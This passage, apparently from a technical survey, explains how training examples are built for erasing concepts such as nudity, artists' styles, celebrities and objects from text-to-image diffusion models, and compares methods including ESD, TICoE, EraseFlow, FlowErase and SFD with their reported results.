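Many paraphrases still produced the copy, so Kumari and colleagues kept asking ChatGPT for more until some produced it less than 30% of the time. They used the ten that produced it least often as anchor prompts and added three that produced it often to the target prompts. They then generated 1,000 pictures from the anchor prompts and used image-similarity scores to discard the remaining copies. Without this filtering, training would have taught the model to respond to the target caption with the image it was supposed to stop producing.

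They tested eight memorised images and counted an output as a near-copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.5. The average rate of near-copies across the eight captions fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. The original rates ranged from 4% for a canvas print of the letter M to 100% for the headline of a video game trailer, and afterwards none was above 1.5%.

These rates are for the captions that training targeted, so a paraphrase outside the training prompts might still produce a copy. The method would help the photographer from the previous section only if she could find a caption that made the model reproduce her picture.

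### Recent methods that train on target images

TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, starts with 200 pictures of the target generated from plain prompts such as "a photo of church". A pretrained classifier helps to discard poor results. Each training step picks one picture at random and adds noise to it. A small transformer, trained alongside the image network, then processes the noisy latent at full, three-quarter and half size and adds the result back to the latent. This is meant to separate the target from objects that merely share its shape or setting.

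The wording of the training prompts varies much more than the prompts behind the pictures. A language model, GPT-5, supplies phrases such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower", and the text encoder turns each into an encoding $e_i$. At every step the program draws random weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and it uses the weighted average as the prompt:

$$e=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i e_i,\qquad w\sim\text{Dirichlet}(1/\tau,\dots,1/\tau)$$

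The weights keep $e$ between the phrases instead of letting it stray outside them, though the program can add a little random noise to it. The loss then reverses the direction of classifier-free guidance:

$$L=\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e)-\Big[\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\gamma\big(\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,e)-\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)\Big]\Big\|^2$$

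The difference in the inner brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction. Subtracting it moves the new model away from the concept, so TICoE needs no anchor. The default strength is $\gamma=1$.

The random averages vary less than the formula might suggest. With 30 phrases and the default $\tau=0.7$, a typical draw spreads its weight over the equivalent of about 18 phrases. Most training prompts are therefore close to the overall average, and the network is rarely trained on anything close to a single phrase, which is what a user would type. The images vary even less. However many descriptions of a church the language model generates, "a photo of church" will mostly produce photographs of typical churches, and drawings or interiors may be rare.

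VisualErase also trains on pictures of the target, but it pairs them with edited copies that remove the concept and leave the rest unchanged. A Van Gogh becomes a realistic scene with the same layout, Taylor Swift's face becomes a synthetic one with the same pose, and a nude figure gets clothes. Xiang and colleagues discard any edit that fails to remove the concept or that alters the rest of the picture. They used 1,000 pairs for Van Gogh (ten edits of each of 100 sources), 50 for Taylor Swift and 109 for nudity.

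If $z^{\text{src}}$ is the source latent and $z^{\text{ref}}$ the edited one, the correct prediction for the noisy source is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t^{\text{src}}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the noise that would have turned the edited picture into the noisy source. The network learns to predict it with either the source prompt or an empty one. A separate loss keeps the network's predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the frozen original. In the Van Gogh test above, all seven attacks failed against VisualErase, including the one without text. This is the developers' own result for a single style, but it fits the idea that the network has to train on noisy pictures of the target before it will stop completing them.

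### How varied the prompts need to be

*Beyond Text Prompts* tests different numbers of phrases for erasing "gun". Without the averaged phrases, UDA brought guns back in 38% of attempts. Success fell to 26% with 10 phrases, 12% with 20 and 2% at the default setting, apparently about 30, then rose to 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. The researchers attribute the rise to redundancy, but it seems unlikely that a few extra phrases would increase attack success tenfold. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so the 2% result may be partly luck. The drop from 38% to 12% supports using varied phrases more strongly than the 2% result supports any particular number of them.

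The researchers also tried the same phrases with other erasure methods. UDA's success rate fell from 36% to 20% against UCE, the formula-based edit, but stayed at 20% against ESD, which generates its examples during training. Broader wording evidently helps some methods but not others.

They also varied the number of pictures. With 100 instead of 200, ordinary prompts still produced almost no guns, but the model got noticeably worse at drawing related objects. Using 300 brought no further benefit over 200. Kumari and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern with Grumpy Cat, where the extra pictures also mostly helped to protect related concepts.

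Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that a name alone, such as "Henry Cavill", covers only a small part of what a model has learned about the actor. Their add-on, Diversified Unlearning, puts the target and the anchor in the same context, for example by pairing "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" with "a photo of a man waving". This pairing is close to what Kumari and colleagues did with their 200 swapped prompts, although the paper describes its framework as the first of its kind. The newer contribution is testing how the pairing affects methods that normally train on a name alone. Most of those methods make their examples during training, but the results are still useful for designing a fixed set.

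A language model writes the prompts. To check each one, Pham and colleagues generate several images from it with different random seeds, run a recognition model on the images, and keep the prompt only if it reliably produces the target. They use 20 prompts per concept for most methods.

UCE needs different treatment because it changes the matrices that process the text encodings, and fitting them to erase "Henry Cavill waving" would also damage "waving". Pham and colleagues instead replace 0.1% of the name's encoding with the encoding of related phrases such as "a man".

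They erased ten celebrities at once and had a vision-language model rate how closely the outputs resembled reference pictures, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Erased celebrities, name only → varied (lower is better) | Other celebrities, name only → varied (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 31.7 → 46.2 |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1 | 15.0 → 51.2 |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 76.7 → 75.1 |
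| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 31.4 → 24.4 |

Varied prompts roughly halved the resemblance for ESD, AP and ACE, and for ESD and AP they also preserved the ability to draw other celebrities much better. UCE improved less and lost some of that ability by this measure. When Pham and colleagues mixed random noise, instead of related phrases, into the encoding of each name, erasure was almost identical (2.9) and the score for other celebrities rose to 37.0. The benefit for UCE therefore seems to come mostly from disturbing the encoding slightly rather than from the meaning of the added phrases.

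Adding more prompts soon stopped helping. For Henry Cavill alone, ESD scored 8.2 with the bare name, 0.35 with five varied prompts and 0.05 with 20 or 50. Prompts that added short actions or simple interactions worked well, but long scene descriptions weakened erasure, probably because they made the actor a minor part of the picture.

Training with varied prompts can also make erasure less reliable for plain prompts. Pham and colleagues used ESD to erase five objects at once. When they trained with names alone, plain prompts such as "image of cassette player" produced images without the object 93% of the time, compared with 69% when they trained with varied prompts. For prompts with some added context, the rates were 64% with names alone and 86% with varied prompts. The obvious remedy is to include the plain name among the varied prompts.

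The other gap appears when a prompt describes the target without naming it. Pham and colleagues erased the video game character Mario and then asked for a short Italian plumber with a red hat and blue overalls. With ESD, the resemblance score was 48.5 after training on the name and 59.1 after training on varied prompts. AP and a related method, AGE, did improve with varied prompts, but all the training prompts still contained the name. A developer worried about such descriptions should include some in the prompt set.

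### Checking the pictures

A plain prompt can produce a poor image of a common object. *Beyond Text Prompts* added random descriptive phrases to its prompts because "a photo of a gun" sometimes failed to produce a realistic gun. A developer should look at a few dozen images before generating the full set, since improving the prompt can take less work than discarding most of the output.

Prompts for scenes the artist never painted carry a different risk. Pham and colleagues asked for "a fox with a bushy tail" in the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, who, as far as they know, never painted one. They suspect that such images show too little of her style to support erasure. Their results for her style were mixed, and some methods erased it less well. Prompts based on subjects the artist painted would be safer.

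Automatic filters help with large sets, but the rule for accepting a picture can matter as much as the classifier. When Pham and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "a photo of Cassette Player", an image classifier ranked "cassette player" first for only 5% of the pictures but among its five best guesses for 97%. A filter that required first place would have discarded 95% of the set. For churches, the figures were 86% and 100%. Some classifiers also produce too many false positives. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, often flags censored or harmless pictures, so a filter that uses it could keep many pictures that don't show the target.

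Another option is to score each picture against several short descriptions of the concept. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) averages a picture's CLIP similarity to phrases that don't mention the scene, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". It uses the score during training, but the score would also work as a filter. The developer would have to set the threshold by looking at pictures on either side of it.

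The classifier used to evaluate the erased model should be different from the one used to filter the training images. If the same classifier does both, it will discard training images that show the concept in unusual forms it can't recognise, and then miss those forms in the erased model's outputs.

The developer has to compare the pictures with one another to check that the set includes different views, settings and media, because a filter that checks one picture at a time would pass a thousand nearly identical pictures of Grumpy Cat. If most of the pictures look alike, the remedy is to write more varied prompts or lower the guidance weight, since more pictures from the same prompts will mostly repeat what is already there.

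## Generating examples during erasure training

In on-the-fly generation, the program makes new examples at every training step instead of using a fixed set, and normally discards them after use. Many are only partly denoised, so they never become finished pictures. The developer needs a prompt and the model, but no pictures of the target.

Either the frozen original model or the copy being trained can generate the examples. The two are identical at the first step and become less alike with each update. The frozen original keeps producing the target concept throughout training, while the copy produces what a user would get from it at that point.

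### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early method of this kind that later papers still use as a baseline. Unlike the method of Kumari and colleagues, ESD starts with only the concept's name.

The aim is to make a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

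$$p_\theta(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of erasure. By Bayes' rule, $p_{\text{orig}}(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p_{\text{orig}}(x\mid c)/p_{\text{orig}}(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x)=\nabla\log p_{\text{orig}}(x)-\eta\big(\nabla\log p_{\text{orig}}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p_{\text{orig}}(x)\big)$$

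At a given noise level, each of these gradients equals a noise prediction up to a scaling factor. Replacing them with predictions leads to the loss

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\Big[\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\big(\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)\Big]\Big\|^2$$

This is the reversed guidance that TICoE later applied to stored pictures. In ESD, each update makes its own $z_t$:

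1. Start from pure noise and denoise it with the target prompt, stopping partway at step $t$.
2. Run the frozen original on the result twice, once with the target prompt and once with an empty one.
3. Combine the two predictions into the negatively guided target in the square brackets.
4. Update the model so that its prediction for the target prompt moves towards that target.

Accounts of ESD differ on which copy of the model carries out step 1. Gandikota and colleagues state explicitly in their paper that the model being trained does the sampling and the frozen original only supplies the two predictions. On their project page, however, they emphasise the generative ability of the pre-trained model, and Xue and colleagues describe $z_t$ only as a random noise latent.

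A small invented example shows one update. Suppose a latent had only two numbers and the target concept were "church". For some $z_t$, the frozen original predicts the noise (0.8, 0.1) with the prompt and (0.5, 0.3) without it, so the word "church" adds (0.3, −0.2). With $\eta=1$, the program subtracts this from the prediction without the prompt:

$$(0.5,\,0.3)-(0.3,\,-0.2)=(0.2,\,0.5)$$

At the first update, the model being trained still predicts (0.8, 0.1). Its error is (0.6, −0.4), so the loss is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The gradient with respect to the prediction is twice the error, (1.2, −0.8). A gradient step of size 0.05 applied directly to the prediction would move it to (0.74, 0.14) and lower the loss to 0.42. The actual step changes the network's weights, so it also alters predictions for other latents and prompts.

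If training reached the target exactly and left the unprompted prediction unchanged, "church" would add (−0.3, 0.2) to that prediction instead of (0.3, −0.2). Classifier-free guidance would then amplify the push away from churches at generation time. No term in the loss determines what should appear instead, which may explain why ESD tends to map an erased concept to unrelated ones, as *All but One* (2023) reports.

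### What ESD removed and what it left

Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 updates, using one latent per update. They tested two versions of the method. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt enters the image network, and suits artists' names. ESD-u changes all the other weights in that network and suits nudity, which can appear without any explicit word in the prompt.

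To test the erasure of artists' styles, 13 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The average rating was 3.21 for Stable Diffusion's imitations and 1.12 for pictures generated after ESD-x had erased the style. On I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, erasing nudity reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

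Raising $\eta$ removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. At $\eta=1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy on those pictures by 7%. At $\eta=10$, it removed 92% and reduced that accuracy by 34%.

Objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, erasure reduced the classifier's average recognition rate for the target class from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the average for the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of images after they were erased. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD sometimes removed only a distinctive part of an object, such as the cross on a church, and left the building. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), ESD again failed to remove churches and was the least effective of the compared methods at erasing objects.

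*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model, because of the model's scheduler, which sets the noise levels during generation. That claim seems too strong if applied to flow-matching models in general. They can also make predictions with and without a prompt, and other researchers have since run ESD on FLUX, although it erased little.

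### Training a one-step generator

Running even part of the sampler for every update is slow. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (SFD; Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) avoids this with a generator $g_\theta$ that turns noise and a class label or prompt into a finished image in one pass. SFD trains this generator and removes the concept from it at the same time, without any real images.

SFD uses three networks, which in the standard version all start from the original model's weights. The first is the original model, which stays frozen. The second is the generator, which makes all the training images and is updated throughout training. The third learns to denoise the generator's images and so estimates their score, the direction in which their probability density rises fastest at each noise level. SFD needs this third network because the generator outputs images rather than scores.

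To forget a class, the program generates a picture for the target label, adds noise to it, and compares two scores:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\omega_t\,\big\|s_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,c_{\text{anchor}})-s_\psi(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\big\|^2\Big],\qquad z_t\text{ made from }g_\theta(n,c_{\text{target}})$$

Here $n$ is random noise, $\omega_t$ is a weight for each noise level, and $s_\psi$ is the helper's estimate. If the two scores agree everywhere, the generator's pictures for "airplane" have the same distribution as the original model's pictures for "automobile", which Chen and colleagues chose as the replacement on CIFAR-10. For classes to keep, the same loss uses the correct label on both sides. Training alternates between updating the helper and the generator, because training the helper to convergence after every change to the generator would take too long.

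The table gives the class-forgetting results. "Forgotten" is the share of pictures for the target label that a classifier no longer assigns to that class, and FID is measured on the remaining classes. SalUn is an earlier method that fine-tunes selected weights using real images.

| Method | Needs real images | CIFAR-10: forgotten / FID | STL-10: forgotten / FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | yes | 98.5% / 7.94 | 97.5% / 26.52 |
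| ESD | no | 91.2% / 12.68 | 92.0% / 39.32 |
| SalUn | yes | 99.96% / 11.25 | 99.3% / 20.78 |
| SFD | no | 99.6% / 5.35 | 99.0% / 18.82 |

SFD forgot the class almost completely and had the best FID on both datasets. Better forgetting can't explain why its FID is better than the retrained model's, because that model never learned the class. Training the one-step generator evidently improved image quality by itself, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of erasure on the remaining classes. SFD also replaces the original model with a one-step generator, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants an erased version of the usual many-step sampler.

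Chen and colleagues also tried SFD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacing Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man". A celebrity detector's score for him fell from 60.6% to 2.5%, about the same as with ESD-x (2.0%). But 34.7% of the ESD-x pictures contained no face, compared with 10.4% for the original model and 1.8% for SFD. The anchor seems to matter because it gives the model something to draw in place of the actor.

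### EraseFlow and whole paths

ESD corrects one point on a denoising path at a time. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead samples a complete path from noise to image with an anchor prompt, such as "fully dressed" when erasing nudity. It then trains the model to follow the same path when given the target prompt.

The loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to a reward. EraseFlow gives every anchor path the same reward, $\beta$, so it needs no classifier to score pictures:

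$$L=\Big(\log Z+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c_{\text{target}})-\log\beta-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

The first sum measures how likely the model is to take the path's steps under the target prompt. The second measures how likely the noising process is to take them in reverse. $Z$ is a single number learned along with the model.

The published algorithm names only one diffusion model, the one being trained, so the anchor paths come from a model that changes during training. Kusumba and colleagues' proof, however, assumes that the paths come from the original model. It concludes that if the loss were zero, the new model's images for the target prompt would match the original's for the anchor prompt, provided that the original already satisfies the same balance for the anchor. With a constant reward, a model that reverses noising perfectly could meet that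 condition only if all its anchor images were equally likely. No real image model is like that, so the proof helps motivate the method but doesn't guarantee its result.

When EraseFlow was used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, exposed body parts appeared for 2.8% of a set of I2P prompts, compared with 13.3% for ESD. When the UDA attack altered the prompts, the rates were 33.9% for EraseFlow and 78.8% for ESD. EraseFlow's I2P rate depended heavily on the anchor. It was 2.8% with "fully dressed", 9.8% with an empty prompt and 38.0% with "a red car". The method performed poorly when erasing many similar concepts at once. After Kusumba and colleagues used it to erase 100 celebrities together, a detector still recognised them 65.6% of the time, compared with zero for MACE, a method designed for erasing many concepts.

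Flow-matching models posed an additional problem because their sampler is deterministic, so the probabilities in the loss are not well defined. Kusumba and colleagues make them well defined by adding randomness to the sampler during training. On FLUX.1-dev, the I2P rate fell from 36.7% to 16.9%, below the 24.6% for EraseAnything, an erasure method built for such models. On Ring-a-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, the rate fell only from 72.2% to 53.2%. Kusumba and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller than on Stable Diffusion.

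### Rewards and teachers on FLUX

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of FLUX. For each prompt containing the target concept, the changing model generates a group of finished pictures. The program gives each picture a reward $r_i$ and compares it with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

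Training makes pictures with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. For nudity, the reward combines a detector's scores with the picture's CLIP similarity to a matching prompt without nudity. For objects and styles, the reward is only the CLIP similarity to a prompt without the concept.

FlowErase-RL needs no images of the target concept, but it uses stored reference images to protect unrelated concepts. On some batches, the model being trained generates images for unrelated prompts, and the reward falls as these images get farther from the reference images in CLIP's feature space. The program uses more of these batches when erasure is going well and fewer when it is not.

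A reward for a finished picture gives no information about which denoising step caused the problem. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, supply a correction at every step. They first use FlowErase-RL to make a separate erased model, or teacher, for each of 12 concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects. A single new model, the student, then generates its own path for a prompt, and at each point on it the program compares the student's next step with the teacher's:

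$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_t\sim p_\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big\|\mu_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{teacher}}(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the next latent. For unrelated captions, the teacher is the frozen original model. This is called on-policy distillation because the student trains on paths it generates itself. An off-policy version would use paths the teachers generated.

These are the two papers' results on FLUX.1 Schnell. DVE is a method that intervenes during generation and changes no weights.

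| Method | Nudity left on I2P | Average over seven nudity tests | Erased objects still recognised | FID after object erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 69.6% | 50.8% | 54.8% | 46.7 |
| EraseAnything | 59.8% | 30.8% | 79.0% | 43.1 |
| DVE | 33.4% | 28.0% | 3.8% | 23.7 |
| FlowErase-RL, one model per concept | 8.8% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 46.1 |
| FlowErase-RL, 12 concepts in one model | 27.9% | 23.8% | 5.5% | 75.1 |
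| FlowErase-OPD, 12 concepts in one model | 11.0% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 42.1 |

The original model's FID on this test was 43.6. The values in the I2P column match the number of exposed body parts that remained, divided by the 602 that the original model produced. Both papers label this column an attack success rate, although it isn't one in the usual sense.

Reinforcement learning worked well for one concept at a time but damaged the model when used to remove 12 together. Distilling 12 single-concept models into one avoided most of that damage. The classifier recognised few of the erased objects in DVE's images, but it also recognised objects that should have stayed only 19.4% of the time, compared with 98.1% for FlowErase-RL.

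Sun and colleagues' ESD baseline may be weaker than it should be. When they ran ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 357 of 621 nudity detections (57%) remained, while Gandikota and colleagues reported that 134 of 796 (17%) remained on the same model. In Sun and colleagues' test, the student trained on ESD teachers ended with 356 detections, so training on its own paths brought essentially no improvement over the teacher.

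### Whether the examples stay useful

The argument for sampling from the changing model is that users will run that model rather than the original, and in use it denoises latents it has produced itself. After some training, it may generate forms of the concept that the original rarely generated, such as churches without crosses. Neither a fixed set of images nor fresh samples from the frozen original would contain many of these.

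The best evidence for generating examples during training comes from EraseFlow. When Kusumba and colleagues erased nudity, results improved as they replaced the anchor path more often over the 20 training iterations. But more frequent replacement also means more distinct paths, which the frozen original model could have supplied just as well. For artists' styles, they chose a setting that apparently reuses one path throughout, which is closer to a fixed set with a single example. Sun and colleagues also leave the question open, because in their main experiments they never train the student on the teachers' paths for comparison.

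After ESD was used to erase churches, more than half of the test pictures were still recognisable as churches. This counts against the argument for generating examples during training. ESD takes its examples from the model as it changes, so churches without crosses should have appeared among them and been corrected further.

Sampling from the model being trained also becomes less useful as training succeeds. Once the model's samples for the training prompt stop showing the target, training moves to other regions of latent space, even though the model may still be able to draw the target from another prompt. If only 1% of samples still showed churches during the last 500 updates of an ESD run, those updates would include about five churches. The problem is less severe for very noisy latents, because they are compatible with many different pictures, but the less noisy ones would almost all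 be of something else.

How much this matters depends on the method:

- In FlowErase-RL, the useful signal can disappear completely. If a group's rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last picture gets an $A_i$ of about −1.7 and the others 0.6. If all four pictures are free of the concept and score 0.9, every difference is zero. If their scores differ only by small accidents, dividing by $\sigma_r$ enlarges those accidents.
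- EraseFlow samples the anchor, which the model should still be able to draw, so its examples don't run out. They never show the target in the first place, however.
- For SFD on CIFAR-10, running out of airplanes does little harm. The generator accepts only ten labels, so a user has no other wording to try. A text-to-image model offers no such protection.

The gap between ESD's 13.3% on I2P prompts and 78.8% under UDA is consistent with this concern but doesn't establish the cause. UCE, which doesn't train on samples, had a similar gap in the same tests, from 19.7% to 87.3%.

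AdvUnlearn provides more direct evidence. It applies the ESD loss to adversarial prompts, which are chosen to bring the concept back, so the training examples keep showing what remains of the concept in the model. In Kusumba and colleagues' tests, the UDA attack succeeded against it only 16.9% of the time. The adversarial prompts may not fully explain this result, because AdvUnlearn also changes the text encoder instead of the image network and adds a loss for retained prompts. Its FID was 21.6, compared with 18.8 for ESD.

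In two experiments, erasure weakened slightly with longer training, as one might expect if the examples had stopped being useful. In a variant of SFD that trains the one-step generator before erasing, forgetting reached 99.5% within about 1,500 steps, peaked and then fell slightly. In FlowErase-OPD, the nudity remaining on I2P rose from 10.6% after 2,000 epochs to 12.8% after 4,000. Sun and colleagues attribute the FlowErase-OPD result to the growing influence of the frozen original model as a teacher. That explanation is at least as plausible, since the captions used with this teacher describe many people.

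A developer can check whether the model still generates the target by saving some finished samples during training and running a detector on them. Once the target has disappeared from the samples, more updates with the same prompt are unlikely to remove much of what remains of it in the model. The developer could then switch to prompts that still produce the target, or generate some of the latents with the frozen original model, which ESD already keeps in memory.

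## Collecting images of the concept

Collected images can show a concept in ways that the model hasn't learned to generate, but somebody has to find, check and prepare them. Unlike data unlearning, concept erasure doesn't need the exact files that the model trained on, so it can use other pictures of the concept.

Collected images are most useful when the model generates poor images of the target. When Fuchi and Takagi prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for cassette players, a classifier recognised the object in only 12% of the images. Such a concept may still need erasing, because a better prompt could produce a good likeness. Training on the model's own poor images would give the network few inputs that resemble the concept.

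Real examples define some concepts, such as one person's face or one artist's work. A model imitating a little-known illustrator may blend her drawings with those of similar artists, which only a comparison with her own work can reveal. Collected images are also useful for tests that must not depend on the model's outputs. If a model draws Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape, a detector trained on its pictures could fail to recognize the real shape.

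### Preparing the set

If an illustrator permits a developer to use her work to erase her style, her own archive is a better source than an image search, which would also return imitations and generated pictures. The developer should choose work that varies in period, medium and subject, because training removes the style mostly from pictures like those in the training set.

Each picture needs labels for its style and main objects. If the labels show that half the drawings contain foxes, the developer can add drawings of other subjects before training, to avoid damaging the model's ability to generate foxes while erasing the style.

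The web holds many copies of popular pictures, so a single poster might supply 30 of 100 training examples. Comparing file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) finds exact copies, and a copy-detection score such as SSCD can find resized or cropped ones. Removing duplicates before setting aside test pictures helps keep copies of training pictures out of the test.

Training can also remove unrelated content that recurs across the set. If every photograph of an actor shows a dark suit, the developer can add photographs with other clothes, crop to the face, or use a mask to exclude chosen areas from the loss. Painting those areas grey would be simpler, but the network would then train on grey patches that it rarely generates. Stable Diffusion's latent grid is too coarse for a mask to follow fine edges such as hair.

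Captions should name the target concept as users would and describe the picture accurately. Fuchi and Takagi avoided writing a caption for each picture by choosing a stock phrase at random for each update, such as "a bright photo of the" or "a dark photo of the", and adding the concept's name. Some of those captions must have described their pictures inaccurately.

The developer should record each file's source, creator, and licence or permission, along with what anyone shown in it has agreed to. Permission to display a portrait doesn't necessarily cover training on it. If someone later withdraws consent, the record helps the developer find every cropped or masked copy.

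### Erasing a concept with four pictures

Fuchi and Takagi's 2024 method needs only four real images. It raises the loss on them in batches of two, passing over the set four times for a proper noun (eight updates) or five times for a common noun (ten updates). Training changes the text encoder's feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately, and its final self-attention layer, which combines information across words. Fuchi and Takagi report that the method runs in 7 to 8 seconds, compared with an hour for ESD-x and ten minutes for UCE.

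Fuchi and Takagi tested it on the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs. The classifier's average recognition rate fell from 85% before erasure to 2.6% after, when the highest rate for any class was 15%, for golf balls. However, the test prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, was also one of the training phrases, so these rates don't show how the model responds to other wording. The classifier recognized no churches or parachutes after erasure, yet elsewhere in the paper Fuchi and Takagi present pictures of both as failures.

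Erasure worked less well with fewer images. The Eiffel Tower remained clearly recognisable when random noise replaced the pictures, and with two pictures it was still present but harder to make out in some outputs. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that the method needs diverse images, which is plausible, but they judged only one landmark and did so by eye.

Fuchi and Takagi also tried four generated pictures of the Eiffel Tower. Some outputs no longer showed the tower, and in others they couldn't tell what the model had drawn. Real photographs led the model to draw other towers instead, while generated ones led it to draw buildings. They prefer the towers but acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

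Erasing the Eiffel Tower or Monet's style hardly changed FID on general captions. But after Monet's style was erased, the FID between the new model's Van Gogh-style pictures and the original model's was 252, compared with 49 for UCE. Even if the original model's pictures are an imperfect reference, a difference this large suggests that erasing Monet's style also affected Van Gogh's.

More recent methods, such as TICoE and VisualErase, use larger sets. Four photographs may be enough for a quick trial, but they can show only a few of the ways a concept might appear.

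### UnlearnCanvas: every style with every object

A purpose-built image set can be used to test side effects of erasure that pictures of the target concept alone can't. For *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected 20 photographs of each of 20 objects from the stock-photo site Pexels and used Fotor, a photo-editing service, to convert every photograph into 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised pictures.

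Every style uses the same photographs, so differences between styles can't come from different subjects. A developer who splits the set for training and testing should keep all 60 versions of a photograph in the same split. The "Van Gogh" pictures are Fotor's imitations, so a method that removes that style may not remove the style of the real paintings.

Before erasing anything, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the whole UnlearnCanvas set and train classifiers to recognise its styles and objects. Without this step, a missing style after erasure could mean that the model had never learned to draw it. They had seen this problem with WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 on it, a classifier identified the style of only 56.7% of the generated pictures, compared with 85.4% of real test pictures. With UnlearnCanvas, the figure for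 generated pictures was 98%.

The fine-tuning in UnlearnCanvas gives every erasure method the same starting point, but it also makes the model's outputs resemble the collected images. A developer using collected images with an ordinary model would face a much larger distribution shift. The fine-tuned model has also learned each style recently from about 400 pictures, so that style may be easier or harder to remove than one learned from a huge web collection. UnlearnCanvas is therefore better for comparing methods under equal conditions than for predicting how well collected images will work on an ordinary model.

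The table gives results for four of the nine methods. "Erased" is the share of images generated from the target prompt that the classifier no longer recognizes as the target. The other figures are recognition rates for content that should remain.

| Method | Usual training images | Erasing a style: erased / other styles / objects | Erasing an object: erased / other objects / styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
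| ESD | generated during training | 98.6% / 81.0% / 94.0% | 92.2% / 55.8% / 44.2% |
| *Ablating Concepts* | fixed generated set | 60.8% / 96.0% / 92.7% | 46.7% / 90.1% / 82.0% |
| SalUn | real images | 86.3% / 90.4% / 95.1% | 86.9% / 96.4% / 99.6% |
| UCE | none | 98.4% / 60.2% / 47.7% | 94.3% / 39.4% / 34.7% |

SalUn has the best balance here, but that isn't evidence that real images work better, because the methods differ in much more than their training images. The classifier's results can also be misleading. ESD often replaced an erased object with a texture like waves or foliage, which the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". When "Sea" was the target, such images counted as failures to erase it.

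Because their images covered every object in every style, Zhang and colleagues could also test erasing combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the requested combination 91.4% of the time, but afterwards only 4.9% of its pictures were correct for the same style with other objects, and 14.7% for the same object in other styles. A set containing only dogs in Van Gogh's style would not have revealed this damage.

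### ForgetMe: removing the object from the picture

*ForgetMe* (Yu, Idris and Wang, 2025) combines collected and generated images. It takes 11,788 images of birds, 20,258 images of dogs and 5,000 ImageNet images from public datasets, and adds 10,000 images of cats generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts written by GPT-4o.

The program automates much of the masking. A segmentation model divides each picture into regions, and CLIP selects the one that best matches the label. GPT then checks whether that region shows the labeled object, such as a cat. If it doesn't, the program tries the next region. An inpainting model fills the space left by the object. If the result scores poorly, a person rewrites the prompt and Stable Diffusion fills the space again.

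The process kept 97% of the bird pictures, 96% of the cat pictures, 91% of the dog pictures and 88% of the ImageNet pictures. Each picture it kept yields the original, the separated object, the object's mask and a background without the object.

Yu and colleagues trained the model on the backgrounds, pairing them with a label for the missing object. The backgrounds act as anchor images that teach the model to draw an empty scene when asked for a cat. Training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network, and ran for 30,000 updates, with one picture per update. All the ImageNet pictures shared a single label, so this part of the experiment couldn't target one ImageNet class.

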